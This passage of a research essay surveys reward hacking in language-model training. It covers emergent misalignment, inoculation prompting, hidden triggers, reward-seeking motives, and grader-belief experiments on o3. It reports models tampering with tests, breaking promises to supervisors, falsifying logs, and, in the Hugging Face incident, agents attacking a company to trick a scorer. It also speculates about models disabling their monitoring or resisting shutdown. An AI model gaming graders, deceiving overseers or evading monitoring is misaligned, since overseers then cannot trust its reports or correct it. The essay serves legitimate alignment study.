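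The dispute is partly about how much of the result was surprising. Azarbal and colleagues weren't very surprised that removing an encouraging prompt promotes hacking, but they were surprised that this effect could outweigh training on answers that were all honest. The formula for changed prompts predicts the first finding but not the second, which depends on the relative sizes of the two effects.

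One commenter raised a more basic doubt about the claim that reward reinforces whatever produced the behaviour. An update favours whatever change most easily makes the output more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced it. The objection is weaker for written reasoning, because that reasoning is part of the output and the update directly makes it more likely. The experiment therefore supports Turner's claim more strongly for what the model writes than for computations inside the network.

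*Steering RL Training* has a related result from actual reinforcement learning. In some runs, the experimenters used the true tests to identify every hack and exclude it from the updates. Hacking still rose to 0.9 per cent, and the model increasingly tried to replace the checking function. The experimenters didn't count a correct program as a hack even if it replaced the function, so such programs stayed in the updates and earned full reward. Penalising the hacks instead of excluding them held hacking near zero, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged related behaviour.

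Whether those rewards were correct depends on what the designers intended to score. If they cared only about whether the program worked, the rewards had no error. If they also wanted the model to leave the checking function alone, full reward for replacing it was a positive error. The same ambiguity applies to GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, whose labels were perfect for the programs but not necessarily for the reasoning.

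### Hacks that lead to other misbehaviour

Wrong rewards can affect behaviour well outside the task where they occurred. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad behaviour produces broader and often worse misbehaviour.

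In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on the reward hacking examples from Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks*. Closely matched examples without the misbehaviour did not produce it. But a new dataset of odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, also made the model somewhat misaligned. The model can evidently draw a broad conclusion from harmless examples, so the harm a hack does is a poor guide to what the model will learn from it.

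Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every example in the dataset, including examples the model would almost never produce. In reinforcement learning, an exploit that the model produces one time in a million rarely enters an update. The fine-tuning experiments therefore show what a model might learn from hacks if training rewarded them, but not whether reinforcement learning would reward them.

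Results from reinforcement learning partly fill this gap. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes earlier work in which models trained on a series of gameable tasks went on to edit their own reward function or alter task checklists to look more successful. Those models were built for research and lacked the usual training to be harmless and honest. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses in production.

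*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated emergent misalignment from hacks learned in reinforcement learning, using a simple open-source environment and four or five runs per condition. Without countermeasures, models that learned to hack became more misaligned on other evaluations. Training in environments that resisted hacking reduced the effect, which supports the view that the rewarded hacks contributed to it.

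The environment in *Shallow Beliefs* was designed to induce hacking, and the experimenters used prompts or planted documents in its two settings. In *Steering RL Training*, the model found the exploit without such help, but the experimenters measured only hacking and coding performance. Together, the studies make it plausible that an ordinary run could find an exploit and that broader misbehaviour could follow, though neither study observed this whole sequence.

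A model can also start reinforcement learning with some experience of hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. They first fine-tuned models on another model's solutions. When as little as 1 per cent of those solutions were hacks, hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning, became more common and spread beyond the original domain.

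A model that has already learned to hack occasionally is more likely to find a rare exploit. If it hacks in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a hack about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in 125,000 for an exploit with a probability of one in a million. The few examples that taught it to hack would hardly lower the average quality of the fine-tuning data, but later updates would have a hack to reinforce almost from the start.

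### Asking for the hack during training

If the lesson depends on context, developers may be able to change it without correcting the reward. Tan and colleagues and another team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea at about the same time. The method has three steps:

1. Choose an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the given test.
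2. Add this instruction to the training prompts and train on the original answers, hacks included.
3. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the softmax update, which scales the push on the chosen answer's logit by one minus the answer's probability. If the model would hack 5 per cent of the time without the instruction, training on a hack gives a push of 0.95. If the instruction raises this rate to 90 per cent, the push falls to 0.10. The model also learns to associate the hack with an instruction that won't appear later.

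Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt included an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitals.

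Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, only on programs that hardcoded the answer to the visible test. They tried adding four different instructions to the training prompts, and with two of them the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. All four instructions worked better than leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for general solutions at test time. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

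The wording of an instruction can greatly change its effect. In the experiment on flattery, a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the model learned to agree. An instruction to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this tendency, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most of the instructions that worked also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the maths task.

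Developers can look for a good instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between this measure and the instruction's later effectiveness was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the remaining case, none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, but they still worked. This counts against the idea that an instruction has to make the behaviour likely beforehand. Perhaps the model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, learned during fine-tuning to hack when asked.

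*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the behaviour they described, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser. Developers also need to know which behaviour to ask for, because an instruction to hardcode answers might not cover a hack that replaces the tests.

Wichers and colleagues report other drawbacks. Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, became more likely to hack when asked and to comply with other harmful requests. On clean data, the method did not significantly reduce task performance, but it made one model worse at following instructions.

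### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses hacked answers that are fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning an instruction to hack also changes what the model tries and may help it find exploits it would otherwise have missed. Inoculation then has to stop the reinforced hacking from carrying over to ordinary prompts.

*Steering RL Training* found that inoculating runs with an instruction during training only partly prevented hacking after the instruction was removed. Some inoculated runs then rarely hacked, but others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective instruction explicitly described the flaw that the hack exploited, so developers would have had to know about the flaw already. That instruction also caused the largest loss of coding performance.

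In *Shallow Beliefs*, by contrast, inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment in both settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found a substantial reduction in their production setting. These results are compatible with the partial success in *Steering RL Training* because they concern a different outcome, and a model can keep hacking tests without becoming broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues found the same separation in fine-tuning, where a model trained with a prompt that called it malicious and evil still wrote insecure code but seldom misbehaved elsewhere.

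Developers can also generate the attempts with one prompt and update the model with another. Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and colleagues call this *recontextualisation* and tested it in reinforcement learning, and Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce specification gaming. At each step, the model answers an ordinary prompt x, and the reward function scores the answer y. The developers then replace x with a prompt x′ that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and update the model as if it had written y in response to x′.

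In the training run on honest answers, the model generated its answers under an instruction to hack and trained on them without that instruction, so behaviour from the permissive context moved into the ordinary one. Recontextualisation does the opposite, generating answers in the ordinary context and training on them in the permissive one. Training on a hack then mainly strengthens hacking under permission, while training on an honest answer teaches the model to stay honest even with permission to hack.

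With this change, the average update is Σ π(y|x) G(y) ∇log π(y|x′), which is not the gradient of average reward under either prompt. The guarantees for policy-gradient methods therefore no longer apply, even for small tabular policies. The model also learns useful skills under x′, so these have to transfer back to the ordinary prompt.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the usual range of prompts. If so, the behaviour should return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers after several treatments that seem to remove emergent misalignment.

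One treatment mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In another, the user asked for insecure code for teaching, which works much like inoculation. The experimenters then asked open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the training data. For the mixed data, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. For the teaching data, it was a note that the user was preparing a class.

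| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Diluting the bad examples almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but considerable misalignment remained with the coding cue. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have seen little difference between training data with 20 per cent insecure code and data with 90 per cent. Later training on good examples worked better. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time with the cue. GPT-4o trained on the teaching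 data also showed little misalignment, at 0.3 per cent with the cue.

Inoculation prompts also left triggers for misaligned answers, some of which looked harmless. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil, it gave misaligned answers when a system prompt asked it to be honest or to seek the truth. The same system prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

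In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When questions used the answer format from those examples, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time. In nine of ten inoculated runs, the model almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger this behaviour. The triggers were much narrower with a different inoculation prompt, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

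Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by others, whereas policy-gradient reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When the same prompt appeared later, about 12 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22 per cent after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. The improvement also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

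These were fine-tuning runs on filtered answers, so the percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the runs show that an average over ordinary questions can miss what a model learned from a flawed reward. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment that depended on context in a model they had trained further to improve its behaviour.

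### What earlier training contributes

An inoculation prompt can work only if the model connects its words with the behaviour. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt said it was called Bob. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Telling the model during this training that it was Bob protected it from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as telling it to speak Spanish did. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters gave weaker protection.

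The answers in the second stage were the same whichever name appeared, so the model's earlier training must have changed what it learned from them. Earlier training could also affect what a model learns from rewarded hacks. Language models are trained on many texts in which AI systems cheat, deceive people and seize power. Rewarding a hack might make a model more malicious if it associates cheating with malice, but might not if its earlier training mostly presented cheating as a harmless game.

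This is a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, and the success of inoculation supports it. But the experiments don't measure how much of the misalignment comes from texts about AI in particular. A direct test would be to apply the same reinforcement learning to models pretrained with and without such texts.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested a less expensive method, fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents designed to implant a belief that would protect it from misalignment caused by hacking, much as an inoculation prompt does. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but hacking still made it more misaligned. Training on the documents had also raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. Experiments that use synthetic documents to teach a model about hacks therefore need a comparison with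 a model that has been trained on the documents but hasn't yet learned to hack.

A model may also game a task without any update to its weights. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, trained to be honest and harmless, could do this after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts in the same context. Hacking by a deployed model is therefore weak evidence that its training rewarded hacks. The comparison in *Steering RL Training* provides stronger evidence, because the same model almost never hacked before training or after training without the flaw, but hacked about 79 per cent of the time after training with it.

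Rewarding hacks could also strengthen a habit of working out what a grader checks, since this helps wherever the grader is weak. If the habit became general enough, the policy might start choosing actions for their reward. Questions about making money or gender roles would be unlikely to reveal this, because the policy can answer them without choosing between completing a task and getting reward.

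## When training produces a policy that pursues reward

The shaping view and the target view can both be true of one system at different times. For the coding model, working out what the tests will check begins as one of many rewarded habits. If the model comes to reason this way in every task and acts on whatever it concludes, it is choosing actions because it expects them to score well. It then has a reason to use the test file as soon as the file becomes readable, even though it could never read the file during training.

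### The argument that Turner withdrew

Turner argued in 2022 that training would not produce a policy that pursues reward, partly because of timing. He thought reward could become the system's main goal only if updates strengthened computations about reward early in training, before the network has learned anything about it. By the time the rubbish-collecting robot learns what the button does, tidying is already one of its goals. People seem to develop in the same order, since they value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

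Turner no longer endorses this argument, because language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Some of a model's early attempts may therefore contain reasoning about reward, which updates can strengthen. Turner says he made the mistake because he was used to thinking about robots and did not yet understand language models deeply.

He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did, for two other reasons. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act it out because it classifies itself as one. He also now thinks developers could easily make a language model put reward first by instructing or training it to. This second reason concerns deliberate choices, so it is little evidence about whether reward-seeking would arise by accident. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning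 will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer.

Once a policy has learned what reward is, training can reinforce reasoning about reward, but this reasoning will become more common only if it leads to more reward than the alternatives.

### Motives that earn the same reward

In the behavioural selection model, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, patterns of reasoning gain more influence the more they do to bring about their own strengthening. In the median task, for example, some pattern of reasoning leads the model to copy the expected outputs. The copied outputs pass the tests, the pass produces a reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern, which then influences what the model does after release.

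A policy's goal can be any link in this chain. Passing tests is an early link, and reward is a later one. A schemer's goal lies past the end of the chain, in something it could do with its influence after release. All three motives earn the same reward in training, so the updates strengthen them equally.

A drive to see tests pass, reward-seeking and scheming lead to different behavior in other situations. Suppose the released model finds that it could switch off its own monitoring without anyone noticing. A drive to see tests pass gives it no reason to do so. A reward-seeker has a reason only if switching off the monitoring would raise its score, but a schemer may have one regardless of its score.

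A *fitness-seeking* policy aims for influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or for something just before that in the causal chain. Reward-seeking is the best-known example, but Redwood Research describes other motives that training might produce just as easily. One is to seek the *return* on each action, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, a policy with this motive behaves exactly like a reward-seeker.

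Training could also produce a policy that seeks influence after release by being the model that does the work. Suppose the developers offer full reward for failing the tests, as in the experiment proposed earlier, but add that they will discard any model that accepts. A reward-seeker that pursues only reward in the current episode would still accept the offer, but a policy that seeks influence after release would refuse it. Such a policy would also avoid exploiting any reward error if doing so might get it discarded, so developers would see less of its tendency to exploit errors.

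These motives can differ in likelihood even when they earn equal reward. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, roughly that reward is worth pursuing only because it serves a distant goal. If that step never changes what the schemer does in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. A single goal that applies everywhere may also be more likely than a collection of narrow habits, because every task reinforces it.

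Proponents of the selection model concede that an AI's motives may instead depend mostly on reflection, or on processes resembling human culture once systems can remember and communicate. The model also doesn't account for how quickly selection happens, and a motive that would eventually prevail may not do so within a real training run.

### A toy model of how the motive spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay that turns this kind of selection into equations, tries to say when reward-seeking wins. It sorts attempts into those in which the policy reasons about getting reward and acts on it, and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt. Let s be the average reward of such attempts (the reward-seeking skill) and l the average reward of the others (the local skill, so called because habits that work in one environment may be useless in the next). The expected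 reward in an environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

All three quantities change during training, and each lies between 0 and 1. If a separate logit controls each one, gradient ascent on the formula pushes the three logits at these rates:

- for p, p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for s, p × s(1 − s)
- for l, (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while s is larger than l. The essay calls s minus l the skill gap. Each skill improves in proportion to the number of attempts that use it.

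Suppose that a share p = 0.01 of attempts are reward-seeking and always succeed, while the others succeed at a rate l = 0.5, the policy's local skill. The expected reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Its gradient is about 0.005 with respect to p's logit and about 0.25 with respect to l's, which is 50 times as large. Training therefore mainly improves the local skill, and the difference in success rates nearly disappears before reward-seeking can spread. When l reaches 0.99, p has risen only from 1 per cent to 1.06 per cent.

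Now suppose the policy trains on many such environments at once. Reasoning about reward transfers fully between them, but local skill doesn't transfer at all. The push on p's logit is multiplied by the number of environments, while the push on each local skill stays the same.

| Number of environments | p when local skill reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | over 99.9% |

The jump between 10 and 20 environments is abrupt because the push on p grows with p. The tipping point is about 18 environments. If reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 1,000, the tipping point rises to about 180, so a motive that is ten times as rare needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relation, a nearly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The relation also held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty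 and transfer between them depended on how similar they were.

### What the result depends on

This result depends mostly on unequal transfer. If local skill carried over between environments as well as reasoning about reward does, both pushes would grow with the number of environments, and p would end at 1.06 per cent however many there were. Much of what a coding model learns does carry over, such as how to write a loop or read an error message. One commenter on *Physics of RL* made a related point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

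The skill gap matters just as much. If both sorts of attempt succeed half the time at first, training initially moves p neither up nor down, but local skill improves 99 times as fast as reward-seeking skill because 99 attempts in 100 use it. Ordinary attempts soon succeed more often, and reward-seeking disappears unless its own skill is far easier to learn or transfers far better.

The essay also assumes that practice without reward-seeking doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic. A model that has learned to program can still program when it starts thinking about the grader. The essay suggests that dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. It also leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader, which would make reward-seeking harder to reach. The same commenter argued that if the model still needs skills specific to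 each environment, the extra reasoning may not be worth the effort. A penalty on long reasoning, which the essay doesn't include, would have a similar effect.

I think any model with only two kinds of attempt has a more serious gap, because it leaves out the motive that designers want.

Trying to do what the user asked also applies in every environment, so varied training environments should favor this motive over narrow habits, just as they favor reward-seeking. A policy that reasons about the grader earns more reward than one with this motive only where the given reward differs from the intended one, or where the instructions omit something the grader checks.

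Reward errors on visited episodes can therefore do harm that the shaping view alone doesn't reveal. Suppose an honest attempt always earns full marks in 95 of 100 environments, while in the other five the problems are too hard to solve but a weak test lets an exploit pass. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only in those five. If reasoning about the grader transfers, training on those five can make it common in all 100, which gives the policy a reason to look for flaws that no training episode reached.

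Nobody has measured these quantities in a large training run. *Physics of RL* proposes setting the skill gap and the starting frequency by hand in small models, then checking whether training follows the equations. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also stresses the starting point, because the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it explores first.

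### From tampering to reasoning about graders

The older evidence mostly favours Turner. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic put research models through a series of gameable tasks, and by Turner's count Claude modified its reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence that the model had no general urge to seize the reward signal. It is weaker evidence against milder motives, since a policy that wants good scores may not think of editing the function, or may expect trouble if it does. Even this rate could matter in training, because a run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 24 such edits, each receiving whatever reward it specified.

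A year later, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on training models not to scheme. Its appendix contains examples of reward-focused reasoning from a version of o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. *Physics of RL* cites these examples as a case in which reward-seeking reasoning arose without anyone trying to produce it.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed this up in March 2026 on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, such as wondering what hidden tests will check. Metagaming became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, in both alignment and capability tests. In one test, where the model is under pressure to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same,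 so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period. If the monitoring was accurate, the model's reasoning about its grader probably didn't spread by helping it find exploits. It may have helped the model work out unclear requirements. If so, even a fairly sound reward function could reinforce this kind of reasoning.

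Metagaming doesn't by itself show that a model is motivated by reward. A student who wonders what will be on the exam may just want a good mark, or may also want to learn the subject. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they can't read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the model's written reasoning, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that their transcripts even show what they are supposed to show.

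Later alignment training left it unclear what the model was pursuing. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The order of training may not matter much. A discussion under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that such reasoning also increased when capabilities training came after safety training, though OpenAI had not looked into this in depth.

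### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what the model thinks earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

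In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the models couldn't just imitate that behavior. In one version, according to the documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy of the same model learned these preferences in reverse. If each copy writes code the way its grader supposedly prefers, then its choice depends on what it learned about the grader.

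The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that writes double quotation marks because it has concluded that users like them is trying to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They then tested four checkpoints of o3 from its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it was compared with the user, the leadership or an invented European law. Comparisons without the grader changed relatively little, so the later checkpoints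 were not simply more obedient to anything they had read.

The most striking result comes from a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then turns out to need that tool to finish the coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents say | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
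| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in the test with falsified logs. The documents probably made honesty more salient in both conditions, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before with either set of documents. That affects the size of the individual figures more than the growth in the difference between them.

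Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to modify test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The documents covered only matters of style, not such exploits. When the choice was whether to build lists with a loop or in a single expression, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the change from shaping to pursuit, because after training rewarded one kind of exploit, the models followed a grader's preferences more closely on matters unrelated to it.

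According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests a positive skill gap of the kind the toy model requires, although interfering with a network can also lower its performance for reasons unrelated to the grader.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Most importantly, the method can't distinguish between three kinds of policy that would all follow the grader in these experiments: one that values the grader's approval for its own sake, one that wants approval in order to avoid modification or gain influence later, and one that wants to do well by whatever standard applies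 and has no interest in the reward signal.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

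Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that they wanted the information to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some wanted shared infrastructure and credentials, or solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to the task. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they never had to choose between solving the problem and getting credit for it. But they were clearly doing more than repeating a narrow trick from training. They formed a theory of how the scorer worked and set out to test it, which is how a policy finds reward errors it hasn't encountered before.

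Other behaviour fits badly with the textbook reward-seeker, which cares only about its own episode. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to gather information for the others. A few of them expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but a selfish reward-seeker would still have had no reason to help. These agents may have been pursuing a pass for the group, or they may have been following a habit of teamwork carried over from elsewhere, but the investigation doesn't settle which.

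### Turner's test

Turner has said what would change his mind. He would want a published result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70 per cent of cases and across varied tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
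3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Specification gaming is not enough.

A second, stricter forecast is about where the motive came from. It requires the first result and some sign that the model wasn't imitating what its training text said about AI, such as a replication in a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

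None of the evidence so far meets all the conditions. The late o3 checkpoint comes close to meeting the first in one respect. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise and gave up the task in 91 per cent of attempts. But this result covers only a couple of scenarios, and the model didn't tamper with the reward signal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident come closer to meeting the third condition, since they tried to deceive or tamper with the scorer, but their tasks were impossible, so they never faced the choice described in the first condition.

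The test suits Turner's claim, which was about systems that value the reward signal itself, but it is a poor guide to which reward errors are dangerous. A policy could exploit every flaw in every test it encounters and still fail the third condition because it never tries to influence the signal.

### Seeking the score without caring about the signal

A policy like that is the middle case between the shaping view and the target view. Redwood Research includes a heuristic sense of scoring well in a broader, messier notion of reward-seeking. Distinguishing these cases is useful when analyzing reward errors.

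| What the policy has learned | A new flaw in the tests | A chance to overwrite the recorded reward | Full reward for a program that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy expected outputs | Uses it if it resembles the old one | Ignores it | Copies the outputs |
| To pass tests by any means | Looks for it and uses it | Ignores it | Passes the tests |
| To get reward | Uses it if it raises the reward | Overwrites the reward | Fails on purpose |

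For the policy in the middle row, the errors that matter are mismatches between the task and its score, including those training never reached. This policy would not exploit errors in the machinery that records the reward, but a reward-seeker might.

A policy can be harmful even if it never tampers with its reward signal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a powerful agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize control of its reward signal, or it might take the reward function as fixed and force the user to exercise forever, while preventing anyone from switching the agent off. The commenter argued that a system can plan ahead without treating the grading process as something to manipulate, and vice versa.

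A model can also seek reward in some settings and not in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and suggest that a model might rely on habits about pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. For such a model, an unvisited error in a coding test could be dangerous while an equally large error in the scoring of conversation had no effect. The motive doesn't have to be dominant to matter. If a model looks for flaws in the tests in only 2 per cent of its attempts, a million attempts at coding tasks will include about 20,000 such searches.

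## What each account advises for designing rewards

Designers have to choose a reward function before they know what kind of policy it will produce. Some choices make sense whether the policy learns a set of rewarded habits or learns to pursue reward. Others help in one case and do harm in the other.

### Rewarding steps that nobody wants for their own sake

If the policy will pursue reward, the reward function has to express the goal, because the policy will try to bring about whatever gets the most reward. If reward only shapes the policy, the function just has to produce the right updates. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner describes a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. She first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. Lifted paws aren't her goal, but the treat makes the dog lift them more often,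 and from there it can learn to stand. Turner compares the reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He also quotes David Udell's point that it is fine to encourage some behaviour in a child that you wouldn't want an adult to optimise.

*Reward shaping*, a narrower idea than the shaping view, means adding rewards for progress to speed up learning. It helps most when success is so rare that rewarding success alone would produce almost no updates.

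Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a policy that maximises reward can respond to such a bonus. Their example has three situations:

| Situation | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave and succeed with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
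| Terminal goal | M | Return to the common state |

People want the terminal goal, and the instrumental goal is only a means of reaching it. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for every visit to each of the other two states. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

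Now suppose the designers give a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal to encourage progress. Moving on earns an average given reward of 1.03 per step, but staying earns 5, so the policy that maximises given reward stays there for ever. Any reward above εM/(1 + ε) has the same effect. Here that threshold is 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the reward for the goal itself.

Marklund and colleagues describe such mistakes as confusing a situation's reward with its *value*, the reward that can be expected from there on under a good policy. With these numbers, a reward function that is just over 2 per cent value and the rest true reward traps the agent. They prove that any share of value, however small, causes this failure if M is large enough and ε small enough.

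The policy doesn't need to pursue reward for this to happen. If the reward at the instrumental goal is above 0.99, the gradient of the long-run average pushes the policy towards staying there, whatever mixture of staying and moving on it starts from. A policy that never pauses there would avoid this, but only because it never samples the mistaken reward.

Ordinary trained agents have failed in similar ways. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle closer to its destination and learned to circle the destination without arriving. Another agent, in a boat race, was rewarded for hitting targets along the course and drove in circles to hit the same ones again. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, an agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

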